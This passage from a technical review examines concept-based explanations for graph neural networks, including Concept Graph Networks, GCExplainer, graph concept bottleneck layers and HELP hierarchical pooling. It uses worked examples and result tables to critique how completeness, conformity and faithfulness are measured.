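Some of the resulting concepts are tiny. One concept in BA-Shapes consisted of a single node, at the top of a house that a random edge had joined to the base graph. Magister and colleagues present such rare concepts as an advantage over GCExplainer, and these concepts could help someone looking for unusual cases. However, a person can't recognise a recurring pattern from one example. On the two real datasets, the researchers saw so many very small clusters that they also tried shorter codes and settled on ten entries.

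### Rules from a logic-based classifier

A Concept Graph Network feeds the values $q$ into a Logic Explained Network, whereas an ordinary GNN would feed the embeddings into a linear layer. The Logic Explained Network is a small neural network that makes the final predictions, and one can extract a logic formula for each class from it. Azzolin and colleagues use the same type of network in GLGExplainer to imitate another network's predictions.

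The formulas are in disjunctive normal form, so they list alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". Suppose nodes in grids have the code [0, 1] and nodes in circles have [1, 1]. The formula for nodes in grids is then "not entry 1, and entry 2". If grids and circles belong to the same class, the formula for that class is "(not entry 1, and entry 2) or (entry 1 and entry 2)", which simplifies to "entry 2".

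To keep formulas short, the classifier's first layer learns how much weight to give each entry for each class, and training encourages it to ignore most entries. This layer comes from *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021). In BA-Shapes, one extracted rule was that a node is in the middle of a house if it belongs to the concept "middle node on the near side of the edge to the base graph" or the concept "middle node on the far side". A person still has to name these concepts by looking at drawings of the nodes assigned to each code.

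The formulas averaged fewer than three terms across the datasets and were at least 90% accurate on the artificial ones. The researchers measured this accuracy against the true labels, so it has the same weakness as completeness. The paper's main text describes applying the formulas directly, but its appendix describes training a decision tree on the concepts that the formulas activate, and a tree could compensate for a poor formula.

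The formula also does not fully describe the computation, because the classifier receives the values $q$ and the formula uses only the zeros and ones. Nodes with the values [0.21, 0.93] and [0.45, 0.60] both have the code [0, 1], so they belong to the same concept, yet the classifier receives different inputs and could give them different labels. The design guarantees that predictions depend on $q$, but they may depend on more than the concepts a user sees.

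### Accuracy and completeness

Magister and colleagues compared each Concept Graph Network with an ordinary GNN that had the same number of message-passing layers, using five training runs per dataset. The Concept Graph Networks had similar or better accuracy. The largest gain was about eight points, on Tree-Cycles, where results also varied less between runs. The researchers suspect that more stable concepts caused this improvement, but they didn't test this. They also tried three other kinds of message-passing layer on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, with broadly similar results.

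Completeness was up to about 12 points higher than with GCExplainer on the ordinary networks, with the clearest gains on BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Grid and Mutagenicity. GCExplainer did better on Reddit-Binary, though the authors attribute this to one bad run out of five. The published version reports completeness 4.8% higher and purity scores 36.5% lower on average (lower is better).

Part of the gain in completeness may come from how the methods were compared. GCExplainer had 10 or 30 concepts, while the Concept Graph Network's codes allowed for hundreds or more, and having more concepts usually makes the label easier to predict. The decision tree also received the whole concept encoding from the Concept Graph Network but only a cluster number from GCExplainer, so it could use one informative entry of a code even if it had never seen that exact code before. A fairer test would give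 both methods the same number of concepts and hide the individual entries from the tree.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the classifier works from concept values, a person can change those values and run it again. Magister and colleagues adapted this technique, called test-time intervention, from concept bottleneck models, which do the same for images. *Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks*, a workshop paper on the same design, focuses on these interventions.

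Suppose the network misclassifies a node with the values [0.21, 0.93]. Its code is [0, 1], and most nodes with that code are in grids, so users have named the concept "grid nodes". An expert looks at the node's neighbourhood and sees a circle. The code for circle nodes is [1, 1], so the expert replaces the node's values with [1, 1], and the classifier makes a new prediction. With GCExplainer, moving a node to another group would have no effect on the network.

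Interventions raised accuracy to 100% on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid and to over 98% on other artificial datasets. Accuracy rose more slowly on BA-Community. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, it rose by up to about ten points after fewer than ten interventions.

Even if the test set were only a tenth of Mutagenicity, the ten-point gain in the last result would be about 43 molecules. Fewer than ten interventions could fix that many only if each one changed a concept in many molecules at once, unlike the single-node correction in the grid example.

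High accuracy after interventions is also weak evidence of how good the original concepts were, because the person making the correction supplies the missing information. On an artificial graph, anyone who can see the planted motif already knows the answer. The interventions are better evidence about the classifier, because they show that changing a concept changes the prediction in the expected direction, a causal test that completeness doesn't provide. Magister and colleagues also say that interventions can increase trust, but their experiments didn't measure it.

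### How averaging blurs the codes

For a task like Mutagenicity, the network needs one prediction for the whole graph. A Concept Graph Network averages the values $q$ over all nodes and gives the average to the classifier:

$$\hat y=\mathrm{LEN}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes and LEN is the Logic Explained Network. The average dilutes rare concepts. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, three of which form a nitro group with the code [0, 1], while the other 27 have [1, 0]. If the values equal the codes, the average is [0.9, 0.1], compared with [1, 0] without the nitro group. A threshold of 0.5 turns both averages into [1, 0], so the nitro group disappears from the explanation.

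Averaging also discards which entries occurred together in a node. A graph with two nodes coded [1, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] has the average [0.5, 0.5, 0.5], and so does a graph with nodes coded [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1]. These graphs have no concept in common, but the classifier receives the same input for both.

Dilution also weakens interventions. In a graph of $n$ nodes, changing one node's values, which lie between 0 and 1, moves each entry of the average by at most $1/n$. This limit is about 0.03 for a typical molecule in Mutagenicity and about 0.002 for a discussion thread in Reddit-Binary, where threads have about 430 users on average.

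*Subgraph Concept Networks* measured the effect in a slightly modified Concept Graph Network. After averaging, this version applies the softmax and division again to give each graph its own code, and a linear layer makes the prediction. Four of the six datasets are artificial: Grid, Grid-House, STARS (which has one to four stars per graph) and House-Colour (where the colour of a house determines the label).

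| Dataset | Classes | Network's accuracy (%) | Completeness of graph-level concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | 98.6 | 84.0 |
| Grid-House | 2 | 80.4 | 58.5 |
| STARS | 3 | 98.9 | 41.5 |
| House-Colour | 2 | 99.6 | 46.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 78.8 | 59.4 |
| Reddit-Binary | 2 | 90.5 | 61.9 |

On House-Colour, the network is almost always right, while a decision tree using its graph-level concepts does no better than guessing. The averaging must have preserved the information, because a linear layer could still use it. That information was probably in small differences between the values, which the threshold removes. Some of the completeness scores varied a lot between the five runs (the 95% interval for STARS is 25% to 58%), but even the top of that interval is far below the network's accuracy.

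Averaging may work less well than summing. Inserting DiffPool before the average raised completeness on STARS to 99.1%, but DiffPool had put every node into the same cluster, which by its formula sums their values. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding separate subgraphs. It could have come from the sum or from the extra processing that DiffPool adds.

### Choosing the concepts before training

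In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) define concepts for the whole graph, which avoids averaging node codes. They also choose the concepts before training instead of having the network learn them.

Their concepts are small trees that describe a node's surroundings. A tree of height 1 contains a node's label and its neighbours' labels. In the chain carbon–carbon–oxygen, the middle atom's tree is "carbon, next to carbon and oxygen". A tree of height 2 also includes the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Message passing collects information in the same way, with one level per layer.

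The method has four steps:

1. List every distinct tree in the dataset, up to a chosen height, and count how often each one occurs in each graph.
2. For each height, keep the trees whose counts reduce uncertainty about the class label the most. The experiments kept 64 for each of four heights, or 256 in total.
3. Give each graph a concept label for every tree that was kept.
4. Train a GNN to predict these concept labels, together with a sparse linear layer that predicts the class from the GNN's predicted concept scores.

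The basic version derives each concept label from the counts. If $x_j$ is the number of times tree $j$ occurs in a graph and $x$ lists the counts of all trees of the same height, the label is the cosine similarity between $x$ and a vector that marks only tree $j$. This simplifies to

$$c_j=\frac{x_j}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

These labels can also be diluted. With counts of 3 and 4, the vector has length 5 and the labels are 0.6 and 0.8. If the graph also has 12 copies of a third tree, the length rises to 13 and the first label falls to 0.23, although the first tree still occurs three times.

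Another version, GCBM-E, replaces the counts with embeddings from a small language model. The researchers write each graph as a "sentence" whose "words" are its trees, so trees that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. This lets the model represent similarities, such as that between two related ring structures.

The training loss combines errors in the concept scores, errors in the predicted class and a penalty that pushes the linear layer's weights towards zero. At test time, the network needs only the graph. Each class score is a weighted sum of concept scores, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed.

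Niu and colleagues tested both versions on ten datasets. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | GIN, the underlying GNN | Best competing method | Basic version | GCBM-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 | 92.6 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| DHFR | 82.6 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 86.1 |
| BZR | 82.6 | 92.0 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 | 82.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| IMDB-B | 64.3 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
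| COLLAB | 79.3 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

GCBM-E had the highest accuracy on six of the ten datasets and tied for the highest on a seventh. Many of its leads are smaller than the variation between test splits (about four points on MUTAG). Still, it was more accurate than the ordinary GIN on all ten, so the concept layer doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

It is less clear that the chosen concepts are responsible. When the researchers replaced them with randomly selected trees, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points on the four datasets they tried. They take the drop as support for their selection method, but it is small compared with the variation. Random trees may also be informative, since there are many of them and they overlap. Or the concept scores may carry extra information about the class. Training adjusts the GNN to predict the class as well as the concepts, so a score named after one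 tree can shift slightly to reflect something else.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, guard against this kind of leakage. Their graphs have text on the nodes, such as article abstracts, and their concepts are phrases rather than subgraphs. They first train a graph encoder to match graphs with suitable phrases, then freeze it before training on any class labels. A classifier predicts the class from how closely the graph's embedding matches each phrase. Because the encoder is frozen, training on class labels cannot change what a score means, though each phrase is still only a name for a number that the encoder produced.

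### Interventions on the concept layer

Niu and colleagues also tried interventions on the DHFR dataset of molecules. In the basic version, they edited the concept scores of misclassified molecules, which corrected 12 of them and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. Those figures imply about 750 molecules with about 107 errors, so the edits fixed roughly one error in nine. The edits couldn't create new errors because the researchers changed only molecules the network had already misclassified.

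For GCBM-E, the researchers changed the linear layer's weights, which affects every molecule. They did this for two concepts that correspond to a purine ring and a pteridine ring, both known from drugs that inhibit the enzyme DHFR:

| Weights changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purine ring | 11 | 6 | 86.8 |
| Pteridine ring | 8 | 5 | 86.5 |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 87.0 |

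Changing both concepts together made 15 corrections, fewer than the 11 + 8 = 19 from changing each separately, and the net gain of 7 is also smaller than 5 + 3 = 8. These figures contradict the paper's claim that the joint change outperforms the sum of the separate changes, which it takes as evidence that the concepts work together. The purine concept originally favoured class 0 (0.384 against −0.011). The edit made it favour class 1 (−0.037 against 0.410), and accuracy went up slightly. If reversing which class a concept favours barely affects accuracy, its weight is a poor guide to how much the network needs it.

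A further test compared highlighted atoms with expected answers on two annotated datasets. The method scored 91.2 and 83.6 out of 100, against 80.5 and 75.3 for the best competitor. However, the method highlighted the two trees most informative about the labels, which it had selected from the data before training any network. Both versions therefore got identical scores, and an untrained network would get them too. The test is evidence that the concepts are plausible, but it can't show that the explanations are faithful.

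### The layers below the concepts

Concept Graph Networks are interpretable by design, but their concepts describe only the output of the last message-passing layer. The network for Tree-Grid has seven ordinary graph convolution layers and produces codes only after the last one. A user can follow the calculation from code to label, but the layers that produce the code are as opaque as in any other GNN. This is why Magister and Liò object to taking concepts only at the end.

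The Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer is a partial exception. It trains the pooled output of each GIN layer to match trees of the corresponding height, so its concept scores come from several depths. But each score describes a whole graph, so it doesn't show what any one node represented at that depth, or how a layer combined messages from the node's neighbours to produce that representation.

When an expert replaces a wrong "grid" code with a "circle" code, the intervention corrects that prediction but leaves the message-passing layers unchanged. Those layers will produce the same wrong embedding for the next node with the same features and surroundings, and the expert will have to correct the code again without knowing which layer made the mistake.

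## What a last-layer concept leaves out

In 2023, Jürß and colleagues argued that explanations built from last-layer concepts can be oversimplified because they don't show how a network's layers interact. Three of them had also worked on Concept Graph Networks, so they were criticising an approach they had helped to develop.

The objection is stated in general terms, and none of the accompanying experiments tests it directly. It overlaps with several narrower complaints. A last-layer concept may not preserve the route by which information reached a node. The drawing that represents the concept may include atoms with no effect on the prediction. Clustering with a fixed number of groups may group different patterns together, and converting a concept back into a piece of the input may be inexact. Each complaint needs different evidence, and some would apply to concepts from any layer.

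### Different routes to the same embedding

Suppose a central atom has two neighbours. In molecule A, each neighbour carries one oxygen atom. In molecule B, one neighbour carries both oxygens and the other carries none. Oxygens start with the value 1 and all other atoms with 0. In each of two layers, every atom adds its neighbours' values to its own.

| | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| The two neighbours after layer 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
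| The centre after layer 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The centre after layer 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Both centres end with the same embedding, so GCExplainer has to put them in the same concept. After layer 1, the neighbours' values still differed between the molecules, but layer 2 passed only the sum of those values to each centre.

The drawings can then mislead. GCExplainer draws only five nodes per concept. If nine out of ten nodes in this concept come from molecules like B, five nodes picked at random will all come from such molecules 59% of the time. In that case, a chemist would see five drawings of an atom carrying two oxygens and might well name the concept "nitro group". But the value 2 only means that two oxygens are two steps away. The network treats the central atom of molecule A in exactly the same way, although A has no nitro group.

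Someone repairing the network would also want to know how it reached its last-layer values. The values after layer 1 show that the network had enough information to separate the two molecules. If it subtracted 1 from each atom's value before the second layer and replaced negative results with zero, the centre would end at 0 in molecule A and 1 in molecule B. An engineer who saw only the last-layer concept might conclude that the input lacked this information and waste time collecting more features.

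The loss is smaller for the molecule as a whole. All five atoms in molecule A end with the value 2, while those in molecule B end with 3, 3, 4, 2 and 0. The totals are 10 and 12, so a network that sums its node embeddings can still give the molecules different labels. The example also uses single numbers as embeddings and has no learned weights. Real embeddings are longer, which makes exact matches less likely. The example therefore shows that this loss can happen, but not that it is common.

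Some explanation methods keep the route that messages take. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) divides a prediction among walks, which are sequences of nodes with one step per layer. The two walks from an oxygen to the centre pass through different neighbours in molecule A but through the same neighbour in molecule B. A walk also shows whether a message crossed an edge in an early layer or a late one. *FlowX* (2022) makes the same distinction by treating an edge as a separate message carrier in each layer.

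On the path A–B–C, the number at A after two layers of summing is $2a+2b+c$. The input $b$ counts twice because it can cross to A in the first layer and stay there, or stay at B and cross in the second. An explanation that highlights the edge A–B doesn't separate these two contributions by layer.

However, there are many walks. In the two-oxygen example, nine walks end at the centre of each molecule, and seven of them have the value 0. If every atom had four neighbours, three layers would give $5^3=125$ walks to each atom, counting the option to stay in place at each step. Walks also explain one prediction at a time, so they don't provide the recurring patterns that make concepts useful.

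### What the drawing includes

Much of a node's $L$-hop neighbourhood may have no influence on the node's embedding. In the two-oxygen example, attaching another atom with the value 0 to one of the neighbours would change the drawing but not the centre's embedding. If each neighbour had zero, one or two such atoms attached, 15 different drawings would share this embedding (6 for molecules like A and 9 for molecules like B).

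Jürß and colleagues measure this kind of variety with concept conformity. They count how often each distinct subgraph occurs in a concept, including atom types in the comparison, and treat any subgraph that makes up less than 10% of the concept as noise. Conformity is the share that remains. If the 15 drawings were equally common, each would make up 6.7% of the concept and conformity would be 0%, even though the network gives all these centres the same embedding.

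When applied to the last layer of an ordinary GCN, GCExplainer had an average conformity of 16.5% on Mutagenicity and 5.8% on BBBP, a dataset that records whether molecules can cross the blood-brain barrier.

A second comparison isolates the effect of the drawing. Their own method merges connected nodes that belong to the same cluster, so they could draw each concept either as the merged nodes alone or as the nodes' whole $L$-hop neighbourhood. These are the conformity scores for the same concepts drawn in both ways:

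| Dataset | Merging stage | Merged nodes only (%) | Whole neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial hierarchical graphs | First | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Artificial hierarchical graphs | Second | 95.0 | 89.7 |
| Mutagenicity | First | 83.6 | 47.5 |
| Mutagenicity | Second | 63.5 | 23.3 |
| BBBP | First | 84.8 | 33.2 |
| BBBP | Second | 57.5 | 7.5 |

Because the groups are identical in each row, the whole difference comes from the drawing. But larger drawings have more ways to differ from one another, so conformity would fall even if every added atom had mattered. The scores therefore show that whole neighbourhoods are harder to read, but not that the extra atoms were irrelevant.

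Jürß and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole neighbourhood has the advantage of containing everything that could affect the embedding, so identical neighbourhoods always have the same meaning for the network. Smaller pieces don't have this guarantee. For example, two concepts might both appear as a pair of nodes, even though one is the bottom of a house and the other is the bottom of a triangle.

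GCExplainer gives up this guarantee in practice, because its drawings ignore node features and can be smaller than the neighbourhood the network used.

This problem also occurs before the last layer, since the scores in the table come from concepts at intermediate stages. But neighbourhoods grow with every layer, so they are largest for last-layer concepts.

### Groups that join unlike patterns

The user chooses how many groups k-means produces, and choosing more can separate atoms that the clustering merged, but not atoms to which the network gave the same value. Across molecules A and B, the last-layer values are one 0, six 2s, two 3s and one 4. With three groups, the best clustering puts the 3s and the 4 together, which joins the two oxygens in molecule B with the atom that carries them. A fourth group separates the 3s from the 4, but no number of groups can separate the two centres, because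 both have the value 2.

Jürß and colleagues use k-means with a fixed number of clusters. They found that the exact number didn't matter as long as it was slightly too high, because the extra clusters only split a pattern into finer versions. One of their concepts grouped the centre of a house with part of a pentagon. The two patterns look unrelated, but a decision tree given only the concepts in each graph predicted every label correctly. They suggest reading such a concept as "either this or that", where both patterns have the same effect on the prediction, at least in combination with the graph's other concepts.

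Methods that take concepts from intermediate stages can group dissimilar patterns together well before the last layer. Concept Graph Networks take concepts from the last layer without fixing their number in advance. The complaint about grouping dissimilar patterns is therefore about the clustering method.

### Very different inputs with similar embeddings

How much a trained network merges by itself is a separate matter, and the 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues give some idea of it. They call two graphs model metamers if a network represents them almost identically although the graphs differ. Their search adjusted only the node features, to minimise

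$$\mathcal L=\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $h$ holds the activations that the original graph produces at a chosen layer, and $h'$ holds those of the altered graph. These are the results for a GCN when they matched the first layer:

| Dataset | Similarity of new and original features (%) | Nodes with the same predicted label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 11.4 | 96.4 |
| CiteSeer | 8.0 | 96.1 |
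| PubMed | 22.2 | 99.9 |
| Squirrel | 5.0 | 84.3 |
| Chameleon | 7.5 | 88.8 |

A layer that compresses its input can give nearly the same output for different inputs. If a node's combined input has $d$ features and the layer's output responds to only $r$ independent directions of change, then small changes in the other $d-r$ directions have almost no effect on the output. A layer that turns 500 features into 64 numbers has an $r$ of at most 64, so there are at least 436 such directions.

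GCExplainer's drawings show only the members of a concept that occur in the dataset. The metamers suggest that the network would also assign nodes with very different features to the same concept. A name based on the visible members may therefore be too narrow, just as "nitro group" was too narrow for the value 2.

Depth seems to make this worse. The researchers trained four-layer networks and matched the first, second or third layer. To score the results, they combined the feature similarity $S_f$ and the share of matching labels $S_m$ into

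$$CS=S_fS_m+(1-S_f)(1-S_m).$$

The score is high when similar inputs get the same labels or dissimilar inputs get different ones. For the GCN on Cora in the table, it is $0.114\times0.964+0.886\times0.036=0.14$. The score fell consistently with deeper target layers. They didn't match the fourth layer, but the trend supports the suspicion that the last layer merges the most.

These results are limited evidence against concepts. The metamers differ from the originals only in node features, whereas the concepts in BA-Shapes differ only in structure, so the results have little bearing on the houses in GCExplainer's drawings and are more relevant to graphs with informative features. Xu and colleagues also didn't cluster any embeddings, so nobody has checked whether the metamers would fall into the same concepts as the originals.

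The network may also be correct to treat metamers alike. When the researchers retrained networks on PubMed metamers from various architectures, accuracy on the original test set was between 71% and 78%, compared with about 76–78% after ordinary training. The altered features evidently kept much of the label information. A group containing both the original and altered versions could therefore make sense for the task without having a pattern that a person would recognise.

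The amount of merging also depends on the network's design and training. Wider hidden layers improved consistency, and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) improved it most reliably.

### From a concept back to a subgraph

Self-explaining networks have a similar problem when they translate a concept into nodes and edges. In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues tested four designs for this problem on two molecular datasets and two artificial ones. GISST selects a subgraph, while ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN compare the input graph with learned prototypes and display the part that matched.

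The researchers measured how much the predicted probabilities changed when the network received the explanation alone:

$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p(Y\mid G)\,\Vert\,p(Y\mid R))}.$$

$R$ is the explanation, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A lower score is better. They repeated the calculation with random subgraphs of the same size, a comparison that many studies of faithfulness lack.

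ProtGNN failed to learn the artificial tasks, which left 14 combinations of design and dataset. By the reported averages, the explanation beat the random subgraph in nine, tied in two and did worse in three. For GISST on BBBP, the explanation scored 0.22 and random subgraphs 0.15 (lower is better), though the explanation's score varied by about 0.15 between runs. ProtGNN scored a perfect 0.00 on the MUTAG molecules, but this isn't evidence of a good explanation because random subgraphs also scored 0.00.

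In the most extreme result, the part of the graph that the network displayed as its explanation was hardly necessary for its prediction. One version of PIGNN was 100% accurate on graphs that contained either a house or a five-node cycle. Removing its explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in only 1% of cases, while removing a random subgraph of the same size did so in 50%. The 50% may reflect how strange the inputs had become, because a network that gave every damaged graph the same label would also score 50% on two balanced classes.

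Christiansen and colleagues concluded that it is hard to call self-explainable GNNs faithful by design, and suggest that they may be faithful only at the level of concepts. A prototype network computes its prediction from the prototypes that the input activates, so a list of those prototypes correctly describes the final step. But prototypes usually don't map one-to-one to sets of nodes and edges, so an explanation that shows them as a subgraph isn't guaranteed to be faithful. In the two-oxygen example, "the centre's value is 2" is true, but it corresponds to at least two different subgraphs.

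This suggestion is plausible, but they didn't test it. It also can't explain the results for GISST, which has no prototypes. Azzolin and colleagues later identified a different cause in networks that select subgraphs: an extractor that encodes the label by selecting an irrelevant subgraph.

Faithfulness at the level of concepts also requires the network to use them, and GCExplainer's clusters play no part in the prediction.

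### The case for stopping at the last layer

In an ordinary GNN, the final classifier receives only the last-layer embeddings, so earlier values can't affect the prediction once those embeddings are fixed. If the network predicts a label for the central atom, the prediction is the same whether the 2 came from 1 + 1 or from 2 + 0. A full account of the last layer therefore covers everything the classifier used.

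The argument does not apply to networks that also connect their earlier layers directly to the final classifier. ASAP, a pooling method, normally has such connections, but Jürß and colleagues removed them to make their comparison fair. The argument is also incomplete because it concerns embeddings, while a concept is a group of embeddings that may differ in ways the classifier uses.

Later embeddings usually form more informative groups, which is a practical argument for using the last layer. In the original GCExplainer experiments by Magister and colleagues, completeness on BA-Grid rose from 0.810 in the first message-passing layer to 1.000 in the last. On Tree-Cycles it rose from 0.841 to 0.949, with a dip in between. But on Reddit-Binary, the first layer scored 0.924, the second 0.969 and the last 0.952, so using the last layer brought little or no benefit.

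The number of expected house concepts recovered in BA-Shapes also does not rise steadily with each layer. K-means found 3, 2, 4, 5 and 3 of the eight in successive layers. When the researchers compressed the embeddings with t-SNE before clustering, they found five in each of the first three layers. They conceded that this arguably refuted their assumption that later layers cluster better, although the assumption held for the other compression methods.

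A short account may also be all a user needs. Yeh and colleagues recommend starting with the layer closest to the prediction and moving back until the user is satisfied, because later layers hold more abstract concepts and earlier layers more specific ones. A chemist who wants to know which broad types of atom the classifier can separate could reasonably stop at the last layer. But an engineer investigating why the network treats molecule A like molecule B would need to go back to layer 1, where the values differ.

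Examining the last layer is a good way to learn what information the final step received, but it doesn't show how the network computed that information. An explanation that covers only the last layer is oversimplified if a user takes it to explain both.

### Why completeness cannot detect the difference

For node labels, GCExplainer's completeness score approximates

$$\max_t\;P\big[t(c(v))=y(v)\big].$$

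Here $c(v)$ is the concept of node $v$, $y(v)$ is its label, and $t$ is any rule that turns concepts into labels. The formula doesn't include the message-passing layers, so two networks that assign the same concepts get the same score, however they compute them. For example, a network that added up the values of all atoms exactly two steps away in a single operation would also give both centres a 2, without first giving the neighbours 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.

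Completeness falls when the lost information matters to the label. If the label recorded whether a nitro group was nearby, and molecules A and B were equally common, the decision tree would be right about only half of the centres. But if the label depended on the number of oxygens, the tree would always be right, and its perfect score wouldn't show how the network reached its prediction or whether "nitro group" was a suitable name for the concept.

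Experiments also show that concepts can predict labels well but explain a network poorly. On the artificial hierarchical graphs of Jürß and colleagues, GCExplainer's concepts had a completeness of 100% but a conformity of 16.8%. The decision tree used only the concept numbers to predict labels, so the wide variation among the drawings didn't lower completeness.

Jürß and colleagues also gave the decision tree only the input features, without bonds or message passing. For BBBP, this amounts to a list of the atom types in each molecule.

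| Dataset | Completeness of input features (%) | Completeness of last-layer concepts (%) | GCN's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial hierarchical graphs | 46.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.1 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| BBBP | 79.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 |

On BBBP, the network's layers together add less than seven points to the score from a count of atoms alone. Someone who saw only the 86.0% might credit the concepts with far more. The researchers recommend reporting the score for input features as a baseline, which would make completeness easier to interpret but wouldn't show how the layers work.

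Magister and Liò compared networks that pass messages in quite different ways, including two that pass them between concepts. On Mutagenicity, final-layer completeness was 71.7% and 71.5% for those two, 72.5% for a GCN and 71.4% for an attention network. They acknowledge that this score doesn't capture the additional insight their design offers at earlier layers.

The original score of Yeh and colleagues seems more promising because it reuses the network's own later layers, but after the last message-passing layer only pooling and the final classifier remain. The function that maps concepts back to activations is also adjustable, and in their experiments it was a small neural network with 500 hidden units. The score can test what a network could do with a set of concepts, but not how the network produced them.

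Measuring completeness at every layer helps only partly, because a pattern can be essential to a computation and still predict nothing on its own. Yeh and colleagues give an example based on the exclusive-or function. Suppose each of two patterns is present in half of all graphs, independently of the other, and the label is 1 when exactly one is present. Knowing whether one pattern is present gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while knowing this for both gives 100%. A layer that detected only one pattern would therefore seem to contribute nothing.

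Jürß and colleagues suggest something similar for their own concepts, whose completeness on Mutagenicity fell from 73.7% after the first merging stage to 70.8% after the second. They argue that a pair of carbon atoms may reveal little about mutagenicity but can help later layers detect a ring. The drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so chance may also explain it.

A network may also leave a recoverable pattern unused, as with the squares that Kazhdan and colleagues added to their graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found unused information in language models on artificial tasks. Shrinking a network made an additional property of the text harder to recover from its activations but left accuracy on the main task about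 the same.

Changing an intermediate value can show how a network uses it. In molecule A, changing the neighbours' layer-1 values from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 leaves the centre at 2, while changing them to 1 and 0 lowers it to 1. These runs show that the centre's final value depends on the neighbours' total, not on how it is divided between them, which no completeness score could have revealed.

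## Merging nodes step by step to show how concepts combine

HELP (Hierarchical Explainable Latent Pooling) builds intermediate concepts into the network's computation. Jürß and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 to remedy the oversimplified explanations they had criticised. The network merges atoms into pieces between blocks of message-passing layers, and the layers that follow work on those pieces. A chemist can trace which atoms formed each piece and which pieces later merged into larger ones.

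Each round has five steps:

1. Run a few ordinary message-passing layers.
2. Group the node embeddings with k-means, using the nodes of many graphs together.
3. Within each graph, find sets of connected nodes that belong to the same group, and merge each set into one node.
4. Give each new node the average of its members' embeddings.
5. Keep the edges between different sets, and start again on the smaller graph.

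In their experiments, Jürß and colleagues used a network with three pairs of graph convolution layers and a merging step between one pair and the next. The network then adds up the embeddings of the remaining nodes, and a small classifier predicts the label. At each merging step, k-means formed 20 groups for Mutagenicity and 15 for BBBP, the blood-brain barrier dataset.

Merging only connected nodes turns two copies of a functional group at different places in a molecule into two separate nodes. It also lets the size of the merged graph vary with the molecule. DiffPool, by contrast, always produces the same number of merged nodes and connects all of them, while the pooling method ASAP keeps a fixed percentage of the nodes.

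### Two rounds on a small molecule

For example, a batch might contain 1,2-dinitroethane and ethane. Without hydrogens, 1,2-dinitroethane has eight atoms, with two carbons in the middle and a nitro group on each, and ethane has just two carbons. Nitrogen and oxygen atoms start with the value 12 and carbons with 0. In each round, a single layer replaces every node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours'. The k-means step forms two groups.

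| | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Carbon in dinitroethane | Carbon in ethane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After the layer | 12 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Group | Nitro | Nitro | Carbon | Carbon |

The two oxygens and the nitrogen of each nitro group are connected and belong to the same group, so they merge into a node with the value (12 + 12 + 9)/3 = 11. The nitro groups are connected only through the carbons, so they stay separate. The two carbons merge into a node with the value 4. Dinitroethane is now a row of three nodes, 11–4–11, and ethane is a single node with the value 0.

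In the second round, the layer changes the row to 7.5, 8.7 and 7.5, while ethane stays at 0. K-means with two groups puts the row's three nodes in one group and ethane in the other. The three nodes are connected, so they merge into one with the value 7.9. The final layers and the classifier then work with 7.9 for one molecule and 0 for the other.

A reader can now start with the second-round concept, "a carbon piece with a nitro group on each side", and break it down into three first-round pieces, then each piece into atoms. GCExplainer's drawings would show the atoms around a node, but not that the network had treated some of them as a unit.

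The concept names still leave out differences that later layers can use, because HELP passes on average embeddings, not concept labels. The carbons of both molecules belong to the first-round concept "carbon", but the merged nodes have the values 4 and 0, and the second round starts from those values. The merging also doesn't explain the message-passing layers inside each round, which are ordinary ones.

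Merging also shortens distances. Suppose a chain of 20 carbons links two rings. Information takes 21 steps to travel from one ring to the other, so an ordinary network would need 21 layers. After two layers, the 16 carbons in the middle have identical embeddings because their surroundings within two steps are alike. HELP merges them into one node, which cuts the distance to six steps or fewer. Jürß and colleagues point out that adding layers instead leads to oversmoothing, where the embeddings of all nodes become similar in very deep networks.

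### Keeping a concept the same from batch to batch

HELP trains on batches of 64 graphs (32 for Reddit-Binary) and runs k-means on each batch separately. A batch may lack some concepts: if none of its molecules had a nitro group, k-means would still form two groups by splitting the carbons. A carbon chain that became one node in the previous batch might then become two or three, and the later layers would have to learn from nodes whose meaning keeps changing.

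One solution is to store the embeddings from a whole pass through the training data, cluster them, and keep the resulting centres fixed during the next pass. The groups then stay the same within a pass but change abruptly at the end of it. Storing every embedding also takes a lot of memory, too much for the Reddit-Binary dataset.

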